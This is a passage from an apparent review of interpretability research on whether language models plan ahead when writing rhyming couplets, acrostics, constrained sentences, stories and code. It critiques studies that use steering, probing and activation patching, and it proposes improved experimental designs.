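Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, including first love and the weather. Newly written lines are safer than published verse because a model might complete a famous couplet from memory.

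A program can score the rhymes with the Carnegie Mellon pronouncing dictionary, which lists the sounds of English words. The program compares the last word of each line from the stressed vowel onwards, so "stayed" and "laid" match despite their spelling. The dictionary doesn't cover every valid rhyme, and a program that compares only the last words would reject the carrot couplet, since "it" and "rabbit" have different stressed vowels. Hanna and Ameisen also counted looser rhymes that share only the vowel, such as "craze" and "page". Their 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time by the strict rule and 80% by the loose one.

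A designer should measure how often a model rhymes before testing whether it plans its rhymes, because the test is uninformative if the model can't rhyme. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line to complete, but it rhymed 78% of the time when another couplet came first.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models they tested. Except for a few that rhyme poorly, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the original one. This shows that the models use information stored at that word. But as in the earlier steering examples, the vector may only have changed the model's record of how the first line ended.

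### Regenerating the last word

Maar and colleagues test whether the earlier words of a couplet's second line lead towards its rhyme. They remove the first line and the last word of the second, then have the model complete what is left. For example, one second line written to rhyme with "brick" was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model again ends the line with "trick" or another word in "-ick", the earlier words lead towards the rhyme, since nothing else in the prompt favours it.

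Some completions will fall into the right rhyme family by chance. Maar and colleagues estimate how many from the average rate at which completions fall into the other families. All 23 models did better than this baseline. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhymes, so steering had changed more of the line than its last word.

The baseline does not remove the influence of the topic, though. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same topic may end in "bright" without any planning. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line keeps its original topic, but the steering vector may carry over some of the topic of the lines used to compute it.

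The measure also can't show how early the preparation began. A model that chose "night" only when it reached "in the" would pass. Deleting two, three or four words from the end instead of one would show how far back the preparation goes.

In Gemma2 9B, much of the preparation for the rhyme seems to happen late in the second line. Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme to two attention heads, units that copy information from earlier positions to later ones. They ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the activations they have under steering. In four couplets, this recovered 59–93% of the effect of steering at the point where the steered line departed from the original. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affected word choice only towards the end of the second line. The model thus seems to prepare only its last phrase for the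 rhyme, looking ahead a few words instead of a whole line.

### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism in the larger Qwen-3 models. These models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. As the line nears its end, features that track how close the end is become active and direct attention to the end of the first line, where the model gets the rhyme sound. Amplifying these features early in the line made most models rhyme more than two words too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". On couplets that the models had previously rhymed correctly, suppressing the features cut rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model.

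The researchers then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and injected features for a different sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Earlier words in the second line also changed, more than they did from random sampling alone. This looks like backward planning, but the new words might not have helped set up the new rhyme.

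To find out, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line and had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The new rhyme was about equally common after both openings. Without steering, the model still completed the steered openings with the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The ending therefore depended mostly on the rhyme sound the model could attend to when it produced the last word, and hardly at all on how the line began. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but show little backward planning, although the results for the larger models pointed slightly towards it.

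They did find some short-range plans. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they amplified such features as the models continued children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase leading up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, prepared for it and stayed coherent.

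### The line break in other models

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two of the model sizes they tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui used probes and activation patching to examine the same position in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The probes were trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the second line's rhyme word better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. For comparison, probes that predicted words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than a rule based on word frequency. Probes on couplets could beat that result even if the model hadn't planned anything, because a first line that ends in "fright" already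 narrows down the ending of the second.

For patching, Ma and Rui paired first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied activations from the model's run on one line into its run on the other, then counted how often the second line of the couplet rhymed with the line the activations came from. The table gives the results of copying activations from every layer at one position, for 100 lines per model.

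| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word mattered until around layer 30, when the line break began to matter instead. The effect at the line break peaked at 0.63 in layer 33, but with only five pairs of lines, the 95% interval was wide, from 0.48 to 0.78. Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. When Ma and Rui changed only the information that these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of lines took the new rhyme. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

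Ma and Rui's experiment does not show that the line break contains a plan, although they call it a planning site. The five heads may only copy the rhyme sound there, so that the model later attends to the line break instead of the last word. The two lines in each pair require different rhyme sounds, so a copied sound would have the same effect as a plan. The experiment also can't show whether the second line's ending influenced its start, because the prompts already contained the line's first few words, as in "and hoped that", and the score counted only the rhyme.

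Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B still planned its rhymes well when they blocked its attention to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. This suggests that the two positions are partly redundant.

A small experiment by Maar and colleagues comes closer to testing for a plan. After a first line ending in "tight", they steered the models at the line break toward either "light" or "night". This changed the probability of the chosen word by up to 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. All three words rhyme, so a change of rhyme sound can't explain the result. Gemma3 27B therefore seems to represent something about the particular word at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, but the evidence comes from a single prompt. Maar and colleagues also didn't report whether steering changed the earlier words in the second line.

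### Stress tests on small models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features that represented a later word and that, when suppressed, changed both that word and the words leading up to it. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only when that word was due, and they seemed to combine the rhyme sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it". This is consistent with the model improvising the rhyme. But the result comes from one prompt, and even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of their poems.

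Jacopin's two papers examine models of this size in more detail. In the first, from April 2026, Jacopin reported that the Haiku result replicates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth, "And found a hidden passage", stops just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 except when the injection was at the final token, which raised it to 0.457.

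That is the token just before the rhyme, so a feature that promotes "around" there only has to affect the next word. In July, Jacopin added a correction to the paper explaining that Haiku's planning site is the line break, which has no effect in these smaller models. Only the finding that a single position matters replicates.

The paper calls its main idea prolepsis, meaning that a model commits to a decision in an early layer and nothing later corrects it. The decision need not come early in the text. If a model settles on "around" in its tenth layer, during the same forward pass that outputs "around", it has not looked ahead in the sense used here.

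The April paper also reported that six other methods, including steering vectors and activation patching, failed to redirect the rhyme, and it originally concluded that only sparse features reveal planning. But it counted those six methods as successful only if the new word became the model's first choice, while sparse features only had to raise the word's probability. Jacopin has since limited the conclusion to the six methods tested.

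### A registered test at the line break

In September, Jacopin tested seven combinations of four models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six public sets of sparse features. Interventions worked only at or next to the final token in all seven combinations, and raised the probability of the new word above 0.1 in only two. Randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at the final token, although that effect was much weaker. The position where interventions work is therefore weak evidence of where the model makes its decision.

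These prompts stopped right before the rhyme, so the model had no line left to plan. Jacopin ran a second experiment in which the prompt ended at the line break and the model had to write the whole fourth line. Jacopin registered the criteria for interpreting the result in advance. The result would favour improvisation if no features for the coming rhyme were concentrated at the line break and no intervention there changed the final word. If such features existed and steering them redirected the line, that would mean the earlier tests had used the wrong features. Jacopin measured success by the share of lines that ended in the injected word's rhyme family.

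Features for the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than elsewhere. Steering at the line break strongly affected the first word of the next line instead of the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with "around", as in "Around the town, she went about", which still ends in the original rhyme.

The registered measure nevertheless rose in Gemma, from 21 lines to 38. Jacopin noticed that it was confounded, because a line that both began and ended with "around" could count as a success. The table shows three ways of counting how many of the 720 lines ended in the new rhyme family.

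| Lines counted | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| All (the registered measure) | 21 | 38 |
| Only those that don't end in "around" itself | 17 | 23 |
| Only those without "around" anywhere | 17 | 0 |

The strictest count covers too few lines to support Jacopin's reading that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. Only 17 of the steered lines lacked "around", so at the normal rate we would expect less than one of them to end in the new rhyme family. The count in the middle row is fairer, but its small rise could easily be chance. None of the three counts supports the idea that the model plans a rhyme at the line break.

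The injected features may have been unsuitable for this test. Jacopin selected features that promote a word as output, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing what led the model to a particular rhyme. Jacopin therefore also tried activation patching, which requires no features. Two poems were identical up to the last word of the third line, which called for a different rhyme in each. When Jacopin copied the line break's activations at every layer from one poem to the other, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The difference could be due to chance, and the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

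This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for the smaller Gemma-3 models. The main weakness is that none of Jacopin's controls was meant to change the rhyme. Copying the last word of the third line as well would have shown that the method can change a rhyme in this model at all. The patching result comes only from Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on these prompts. Jacopin therefore describes the planning site as "not recovered" in small models and makes no claim about Haiku.

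### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Where the intervention took place | Did the earlier words prepare the ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | line break | yes, in selected examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | last word or line break | yes, to some extent in all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | end of the first line | hardly |
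| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3 | last word or line break | not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | every position where a candidate feature was active | no |
| Jacopin (September) | four small open models | every position in the prompt | no sign of it at the line break |

The models really do differ in whether they use the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B use it, while Qwen3 and Llama models don't. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui agree on the models they both tested. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters uses the line break and a Llama model with 70 billion doesn't. Nobody has identified the cause. A model that doesn't use the line break could still plan, either by storing a plan at the last word of the first line or by forming one after starting the second.

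Jacopin's April paper seemed to confirm the Haiku result only because it called the prompt's final token a planning site. The line break is a more informative position when the intervention distinguishes between two words that rhyme with each other, as it did in Haiku. If the intervention only swaps one rhyme sound for another, a model that looks back at earlier tokens can produce the same result.

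Maar and colleagues find backward planning in Qwen3 models, and Hanna and Ameisen find hardly any in the same family, but their tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, which exposes even a slight tendency of the second line towards the first line's rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and the steering in place, so the model can find the new rhyme by looking back, however the second line began. Both results can be right, because the words before the ending make it somewhat more likely, but the model could usually have found a rhyme without them. Studies also define planning differently. Ma and Rui require only that a position affect the rhyme, while Nainani and colleagues require a feature for a particular word that also changes the words before it, so a model could easily meet the first standard but not the second.

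### A couplet design that would settle the question

Experiments so far often change the rhyme sound together with something else, such as the subject of the line or the next word. A better design would use three comparisons that each change only one thing and examine the opening of the second line, meaning everything before its last few words.

Using Ma and Rui's pairs of near-synonyms, such as "fright" and "fear", a designer can change the rhyme sound but keep the subject. The model writes many second lines for first lines ending in each word. The designer then removes the first line and the last few words of the second, and has the model complete what remains. If the model ends the openings written for "fright" with "-ight" words more often than those written for "fear", the coming rhyme shaped the openings. This comparison controls for the subject, which Maar and colleagues' chance baseline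 does not.

Another test changes which words the model may use but keeps the rhyme sound the same. The model is given the carrot line and told not to use the word "rabbit". In the control version, it is told not to use "bunny", which names the same animal but wouldn't rhyme. A model that chooses its ending last should begin its line the same way in both versions. When "rabbit" is banned, it might therefore write "His hunger was like a starving" and have no allowed word that fits and rhymes. A model that plans should avoid that opening only when it can't use "rabbit".

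If the second comparison shows a difference, the designer can look for its source. The first line is the same in both versions, so the designer can copy the activations at "grab it" and the line break from the run without "rabbit" into the control run. The sound and the subject stay the same. If the control run then opens its second line as the other run did, the copied activations contained information that shaped the opening.

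| Comparison | If the model looks back | If the model plans |
|---|---|---|
| "fright" or "fear" | openings lead to "-ight" equally often | openings for "fright" lead there more often |
| no "rabbit" or no "bunny" | same openings, different last words | different openings |
| copied activations | opening doesn't change | opening follows the copied run |

The first two comparisons don't require access to activations, so a designer could also run them on commercial models, as long as those models can't reason in text first. The third can fail even if the model plans, because the plan may be elsewhere or may form only after the second line has begun. Repeating the first comparison with one, two, three and four words removed from the end would show how many words before the rhyme the model starts preparing for it.

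The test needs first lines for which the model strongly favours one ending, because ruling out a weakly favoured ending changes little. Finding them takes a large supply of candidates. Maar and colleagues started with 20 prompts per word and kept only those that produced the intended word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful. The number of different first lines matters more than the number of completions for each. Ma and Rui's five pairs left an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way, and reducing it to five points would take about 45 pairs.

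Two further precautions follow from Jacopin's experience. A line should count as redirected only if the new word appears once, at the end. The designer should also include an intervention that ought to change the rhyme, such as copying the last word of a line that ends in a different sound, to check that a negative result does not come from a failure of the method.

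## Testing acrostics, prescribed endings and stories

In an acrostic, the first letters of the lines spell a word. This constrains the start of each line, unlike a rhyme, which constrains the end, where a model can still look back at earlier text for the sound it needs. Whether an acrostic requires lookahead depends on who chooses the word and whether each line is a complete sentence.

### Three kinds of acrostic

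**The prompt gives the word.** Suppose the word is MOON:

> Midnight settles on the bay.
> Owls call from the pines.
> Oars knock against the boats.
> Nobody is awake.

To start the third line of an acrostic, a model only has to count the finished lines and copy the third letter from the prompt. Agarwal and Kann (2020), in *Acrostic Poem Generation*, built a small poetry generator that considered only words beginning with the right letter at the start of each line. This reduced fluency only slightly. Human raters scored the poems' fluency at 3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.60 when the program did not enforce the letters. Current models rarely fail at this task. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, which averaged 99% when the acrostic was the only constraint.

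**The model chooses the word and doesn't state it.** Suppose the initials have to spell an animal:

> Winter closes in.
> Over the ridge, something howls.
> Lanterns go out.
> Footprints circle the barn.

"Beyond the ridge" would have suited the second line just as well, but no English word begins with WB. The early letters therefore have to fit a word that the model completes only later. But this takes less lookahead than it seems to, because after two lines the model only needs an animal beginning with WO, such as "wolf" or "worm", and can put off the choice until the third line. If any English word is allowed, a model that follows common letter sequences will often succeed without choosing a word in advance.

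**The sentence runs across the lines.** Here the prompt gives the word TIDE:

> The boat we lost
> is drifting
> down the coast with an
> empty hold.

Each line of the acrostic has to end where a word starting with the next letter can follow. If the third line ended in "with a", the fourth could not begin with "empty". The model has to write "an" because the next line begins with E, so this is the agreement task with a line break between the article and the next word.

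If the model can choose where to break the lines, it can take a shortcut by writing an ordinary sentence and starting a new line whenever a word happens to begin with the right letter. Requiring the same number of words in every line removes this shortcut.

### A model that stated its own acrostic

In one informal experiment, a model seemed to represent its acrostic before completing it. The experimenter fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten replies whose lines began with H, E, L, L and O. None of the replies mentioned the pattern. When the experimenter asked what was special about its replies, the model sometimes stated the rule in its second line, before writing the remaining three.

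However, the question itself began with "hello". Without that greeting, the earliest correct statement came in the third line, when the letters H, E and L were already a strong hint. When GPT-4o without the fine-tuning was told only to watch the first letters of its lines, it spelled HELLO in reply to "hello" and HOWDY in reply to "howdy". Models were harder to train on less familiar words, and the experimenter reported no case of a model stating one of those words early.

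Even without the greeting, a fixed pattern would be weak evidence of planning. Every training reply spelled the same word, so the model could have learned which letter starts each line without representing the word. The early letters didn't depend on any choice the model had yet to make. The early statement is better evidence that a model can describe what it learned in training, which is a different ability from planning.

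Commenters suggested checking whether "HELLO" is active inside the model while it writes the first or second line. This could distinguish a model that represents the whole word from one that represents only the next letter. But a probe would be useless on a model that always spells HELLO, because the probe could output "HELLO" every time and never be wrong.

A better test would use two words with the same beginning, such as HELLO and HELIX, and select one with a neutral code phrase in the prompt. This seems feasible, since the experimenter trained one model to spell SHINE or PULSE depending on such a phrase. The designer gives both runs the same first two lines, copies the activations at the end of the second line from the HELIX run into the HELLO run, and checks whether the fourth line now begins with I. If it does, those activations carried information about a letter two lines ahead, which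 would make the position what Ma and Rui call a causally active planning site. If it doesn't, the model may read the code phrase again when it starts the fourth line.

Only the fourth initial should count as a success, because the model can output an injected word immediately, as it did in Jacopin's couplet experiments.

### How soon a self-chosen word becomes fixed

Self-chosen acrostics are a better test because the word can vary, but there seems to be no published study of them. The following is a proposed design:

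1. Ask for four one-sentence lines whose initials spell an animal. Tell the model not to name the animal, and prevent written reasoning.
2. Take a finished poem and note its word.
3. Go back to the prompt alone, then to the text after one, two and three lines. From each point, have the model write 100 new continuations.
4. Count how many of them spell the same word as the original poem.
5. Compare this with a baseline that knows only the letters so far and how common each animal's name is in English.

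*AcrosticSleuth* (2024) offers a partial precedent for the baseline, since it uses language models to rank possible acrostics in existing texts.

Suppose only five animals are possible, with relative frequencies of 30 for BEAR, 30 for BIRD, 20 for WORM, 10 for WASP and 10 for WOLF. The original poem spelled WOLF. After the letter W, the baseline gives WOLF a probability of 10/(20 + 10 + 10), or 25%. The model's results below are invented. The last column rescales them as the skill score does, but with the baseline in place of chance.

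| Lines kept | Letters | Baseline | Continuations that spell WOLF | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10% | 12% | 0.02 |
| 1 | W | 25% | 70% | 0.60 |
| 2 | WO | 33% | 80% | 0.70 |
| 3 | WOL | 100% | 100% | not defined |

The result in the first row would mean that the model had not settled on WOLF before it began writing. Its activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, and only the random choice of tokens differs, so a model that had already settled on a word would spell it nearly every time. If the model did spell WOLF nearly every time, the designer would have to check that the word changes with the prompt, because the model might tend to write about wolves whatever the prompt.

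In the second row, the word is largely fixed after one line, and the letter W explains only part of this. The line "Winter closes in" may itself suggest a wolf, which could explain the rest. The designer can check this by asking the same model, in a separate prompt, to name an animal that begins with W and suits the line. If it also names a wolf about 70% of the time, the model may have chosen the word only after writing the line.

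Banning a word, as in the proposed couplet test with "rabbit", could help to show whether the model chooses the acrostic's word while writing the first line. The designer forbids WOLF in one version of the prompt and a word that the model rarely spells in the other. If the model does choose the word that early, it should write fewer first lines that begin with W, such as "Winter closes in", when WOLF is forbidden. As with the couplets, the test needs many different poems.

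### Sentences that must end in a given word

Early chat models often failed to end sentences with a prescribed word. *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (2023) asked for five sentences ending in "house". ChatGPT managed two and GPT-3.5 one. In the other sentences, the models used "house" too early and kept writing.

GPT-4 also had trouble with this kind of constraint on *COLLIE* (2023), a benchmark of writing tasks with rules about words, sentences and paragraphs. Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues cite an original score of 50.9% for GPT-4 in *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025). In their own tests, GPT-4o almost always included the required words but struggled to place them anywhere except at the start of a sentence. It passed 24% of the sentence tasks, compared with 95% for o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The website LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 99.0% on the whole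 benchmark. GPT-5 can also reason in writing first, so these high scores are not evidence of lookahead.

The 2026 results are more informative because Vasileva tested several related constraints on the same models. The table gives the average score for each constraint when it was used alone.

| Constraint | Score |
|---|---|
| The first letters of the sentences spell a given word | 99% |
| Each sentence begins with the last word of the one before | 86% |
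| The first letters of the sentences' last words spell a given word | 39% |

The models did far better when they could look back for what they needed than when they had to make a sentence end in a prescribed way. We would expect this if they have little lookahead, but the study did not exclude written reasoning, and models can fail for other reasons, such as writing the wrong number of sentences. Telling three of the models to plan in writing first did not increase how many constraints they could satisfy at once, so a lack of planning may not be the main problem.

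A prescribed ending doesn't strictly require lookahead either. A model told to end a sentence with "house" can write "The dog barked all night" and then add "outside the house". Fixing the sentence's length prevents the model from adding words to reach the ending. If the sentence must have exactly six words, "The storm destroyed the old" can end in "house", but "The storm lasted for three" can't. The model therefore has to prepare for the ending several words in advance.

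The resampling method can also be used here, though this is again only a proposal. The designer collects six-word sentences that the model was told to end in "house", keeps the first four words of each, and has the model complete them without the instruction. For comparison, the designer does the same with sentences about a house that had to end in "roof". If 15 of 100 completions in the first set end in "house" and 3 of 100 in the second do, the difference is about three standard errors, and the required final word probably influenced the openings.

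The designer also needs to know whether other software helps the model. Grand and colleagues had a program run Llama 3.2 1B on 32 drafts at once, force required words into place and drop drafts in which those words were improbable. For example, a draft's score fell sharply if the program forced "Glasgow" after "The year begins". The program raised the pass rate on sentence tasks from 4% to 81%, but the search took place across drafts, not inside the model. *Backward and Forward Language Modeling for Constrained Sentence Generation* (2015) describes another way to avoid the need for lookahead, which is to start from the required word and write outwards in both directions.

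Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, built a transformer that samples several possible continuations and reads them before predicting each token. It did better than ordinary transformers of similar size on several tasks, but on some of these it seemed to benefit from the extra computation without using the continuations. A designer who gives a model drafts of possible endings should also try irrelevant drafts of the same length, to check whether the drafts' content matters.

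### A last line that reverses the first

Suppose a poem's last line must contain the words of its first line in reverse order. "Rain follows sun" works as a first line because "Sun follows rain" is also a sentence, but "The old dog slept" would become "Slept dog old the". The difficulty is in choosing the first line, since the last line only requires copying its words backwards. A program that checks only word order would accept "Slept dog old the", so the scoring must also check grammar.

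A model could still pass without looking ahead by always using a noun, a verb and another noun, or by writing a list. The designer can rule out lists, require longer lines and prescribe a few words that the first line must contain. A useful baseline is how many first lines are reversible when the model writes them without the constraint. A model that looks ahead should do clearly better than this baseline.

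There is currently very little evidence on reversal. In the closest test, Vasileva asked for sentences whose word counts read the same in both directions, such as 5, 8, 5. The models averaged 42% when this was the only constraint. Across the whole benchmark, 19% of the passing answers repeated earlier sentences in reverse order, which guaranteed that the counts matched. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figure was 83%.

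### Later events in a story

Stories have no prescribed letters or endings, so researchers first have to decide what a model might be looking ahead to. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied types of event. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". GPT-6 Sol marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label. In a sample of 30 stories, most human judges accepted 92% of the events.

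Probes predicted the labels of later events from the model's activations at the end of each event. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks events with a label above events without it. The second column shows the score a probe with no information would get, which depends only on how common the label is.

| Model | Label frequency only | Probe, next event | Lead over the better text predictor |
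|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.08 |

In every model, the probes beat label frequency for at least the next four events, but most of that information was also available in the story so far. Jung and colleagues trained two other predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the text up to the same point. The probes did significantly better than both only for the next event. For later events, a quarrel in the story may make a reconciliation likely whether or not the model has planned one.

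The advantage on the next event is modest, and the next event usually begins only a few sentences later. This advantage may also partly reflect the quality of the text summaries. A stricter baseline would be probes trained on a different language model as it reads the same stories. If those probes did equally well, the information would be in the text of the stories and not in the plans of the model that wrote them.

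Jung and colleagues then steered OLMo along the direction that predicted a change between characters, adding the vector at every token in 100 stories for each condition. At the second-highest strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points when steering one way and fell by 24 when steering the other way. At the highest strength, the changes were 26 and 33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories steered upwards contained no events. The other types of event changed too. Gemma had the highest probe scores, but steering it in either direction never produced the intended pair of effects, and all of its stories broke down at the two highest strengths.

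Steering at every token can make a whole story more social, much as asking for more dialogue would. It doesn't test whether the model had chosen a particular event before writing it, and Jung and colleagues don't claim that it does. The experiment also doesn't settle Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture about contrived plots, because nothing in the prompt made an early event depend on a later one. A prescribed ending would create that dependence. The designer could ask for stories that end with a given revelation, remove the endings, and test whether the remaining text leads to that revelation more often than stories written for a different one do.

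## Testing code in which an early choice serves a later step

An early choice in a program, as in a story, often has to prepare for a later step, but in a program a computer can check whether it did. In Rust, for example, a programmer must declare a variable with `let mut` to change its value later. *KRust* (2018) explains that the compiler reports an error if the program changes a variable declared with plain `let`. A model that writes from left to right therefore has to decide on `mut` before it writes the line that makes `mut` necessary. In Python, an import or the choice of a data structure can similarly constrain later code. Unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and check the results, show whether the choice was a good one.

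A model that can write in any order may avoid the problem. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a text diffusion model that often writes the main loop of a function first and then fills in the variables above it.

Code can also mislead as a test of planning, because much of it is idiom. In Rust, a counter that starts at zero before a loop nearly always needs `mut`, so a model can learn the whole phrase without representing the later line that changes the counter. A model can also recover from a wrong early choice, for instance by declaring a second variable with the same name further down. Python functions often begin with a docstring, a plain-language description of what the function does. A model that writes its own docstring has a short written plan in its input before it writes the first line of code.

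### Criteria for a plan in code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in programs written by Gemma-2-2B, the small model that improvised the carrot couplet. They used MBPP, a benchmark of 974 basic Python problems with unit tests. The instruction-tuned version of the model solved 120 of the problems, and the researchers analysed the first 60 of those.

Their definition relies on sparse features. Let W be the direction that a feature adds to the activations, yₙ the token the model is about to write, and yₘ a token that it writes later. A feature at an earlier position t counts as planning if it meets two criteria:

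- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers compare W with the model's stored output vectors, yₘ is among the K tokens that W promotes most.
- **Precursor influence.** For some strength α > 0, subtracting αW from the activations at t changes yₙ, changes at least one token between yₙ and yₘ, and removes yₘ from the output.

A feature that encodes yₘ but has an effect only just before yₘ is due counts as improvisation.

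With 26 layers, 16,384 features per layer and 100 tokens, a single prompt gives about 43 million combinations to test. The researchers therefore narrow the search:

1. Find the features behind yₙ. They keep 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position, enough to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction with all the others set to zero.
2. Discard those that don't encode a later token. Group the rest by layer, position and later token, with about 50 in each group.
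3. Suppress each group at several strengths and let the model finish the program.
4. For the groups that pass, find the earliest position at which suppression still removes the later token.
5. Check whether the remaining features have an effect just before the later token.

This procedure labelled 24 of the 60 programs, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

### A comma written for a later "1"

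In one problem, the model has to sort pairs such as ('English', 88) by the second value. It writes a docstring and `return sorted(marks`, then continues with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `x[1]` is the second value because Python counts from 0. If it closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, Python would sort by subject name and the program would fail its tests.

Nainani and colleagues found a feature in the model's first layer, at the word "sorted", that promotes "1" more than any other token. When they suppressed it with a strength of 80, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and stopped, so the tokens that had followed the comma, including the "1", disappeared. This result meets all the criteria, and the researchers conclude that the model writes the comma because it plans to write "1".

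However, all three changes follow from closing the bracket. That completes the line, so everything after the comma is lost, including the "1". Any intervention that made the bracket more likely than the comma would therefore pass the test.

The comma doesn't depend on the "1" either. Code that sorts by the third value has the same comma, followed by `x[2]`, and code that sorts in descending order has `, reverse=True)`. A model could write the comma because the problem calls for some special order, and work out the index only when it has to write it.

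Two more runs would help separate these explanations. In the first, the experimenter suppresses the feature but supplies the comma. If the model still writes `x[1]`, the intervention affected the comma but not the "1". In the second, the experimenter suppresses the feature in problems that ask for the third value or for descending order. If the comma disappears there too, the feature was not a plan to write "1".

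### The other two cases

| Problem | Early token | Later token | Position of the earliest feature | Program after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by second value | comma | 1 | "sorted", layer 0 | sorts by first value |
| Find the nth tetrahedral number | opening bracket | 2 | "find", layer 0 | adds 1 to the previous tetrahedral number |
| Form the largest number from some digits | digits | sort | tab after the docstring, layer 17 | returns the largest digit |

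The formula for the nth tetrahedral number is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. According to Nainani and colleagues, Gemma opens the first bracket because it is planning the "2" in (n + 2), and they trace this plan back to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But Gemma reads from left to right, so it computes the activations at "find" before it reads "tetrahedral". Those activations would be the same if the problem asked for the smallest item in a list. A feature at "find" may influence the program, but it can't contain a plan for this formula, even though it meets the criteria.

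The paper also identifies the suppressed token inconsistently, as "2" in the main text and "1" in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the case fails the second criterion, since "1" appears twice in the program after suppression.

The largest-number case is much better. The model starts its code with `digits.sort()` and later joins the sorted digits from largest to smallest. When the researchers suppressed features for "sort" just before "digits", the model instead wrote a loop that finds the largest single digit, a sensible program for a different task. "Digits" is a natural first word if a call to "sort" comes next, so the early token plausibly served the later one, though only a dot separates them. The features might also promote "digits" directly. The researchers could have checked this by freezing the other features, as Hanna and Ameisen did for "an accountant".

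### Digits as targets and the "can't say" category

Single digits are poor choices for the later token. A feature that promotes digits in general can have all ten among the tokens it promotes most, so it would count as encoding whichever digit comes up. The digit "1" also has many uses in a program, such as an index, the start of a range or part of `n - 1`, so a feature for it may be unrelated to the "1" in question.

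Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a digit feature by accident, using the same benchmark and the base version of the same model. They were looking for the feature most specific to problems the model would get wrong. The feature they identified promoted variants of "eight", and when they amplified it, the model wrote "8" over and over.

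Nainani and colleagues set some ambiguous cases aside as "can't say", sometimes because the later token already appears in the prompt or in the code so far. In a program that selects tuples, for example, features for a later "for" met both criteria, but the model had already written a "for" on the line above and might have been attending to that one.

The other reason is that suppression can produce nonsense. Suppressing features for a minus sign in the largest-number program led to repeated lines of quotation marks. At another point in the tetrahedral program, suppressing an opening bracket made the model repeat "the". Excluding such outputs is sensible, but it doesn't show how much suppression damaged the model when the output still looks like code. The researchers tried several suppression strengths, and a moderately damaged model may well fall back on a shorter or more common program.

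### What an unrelated feature would do

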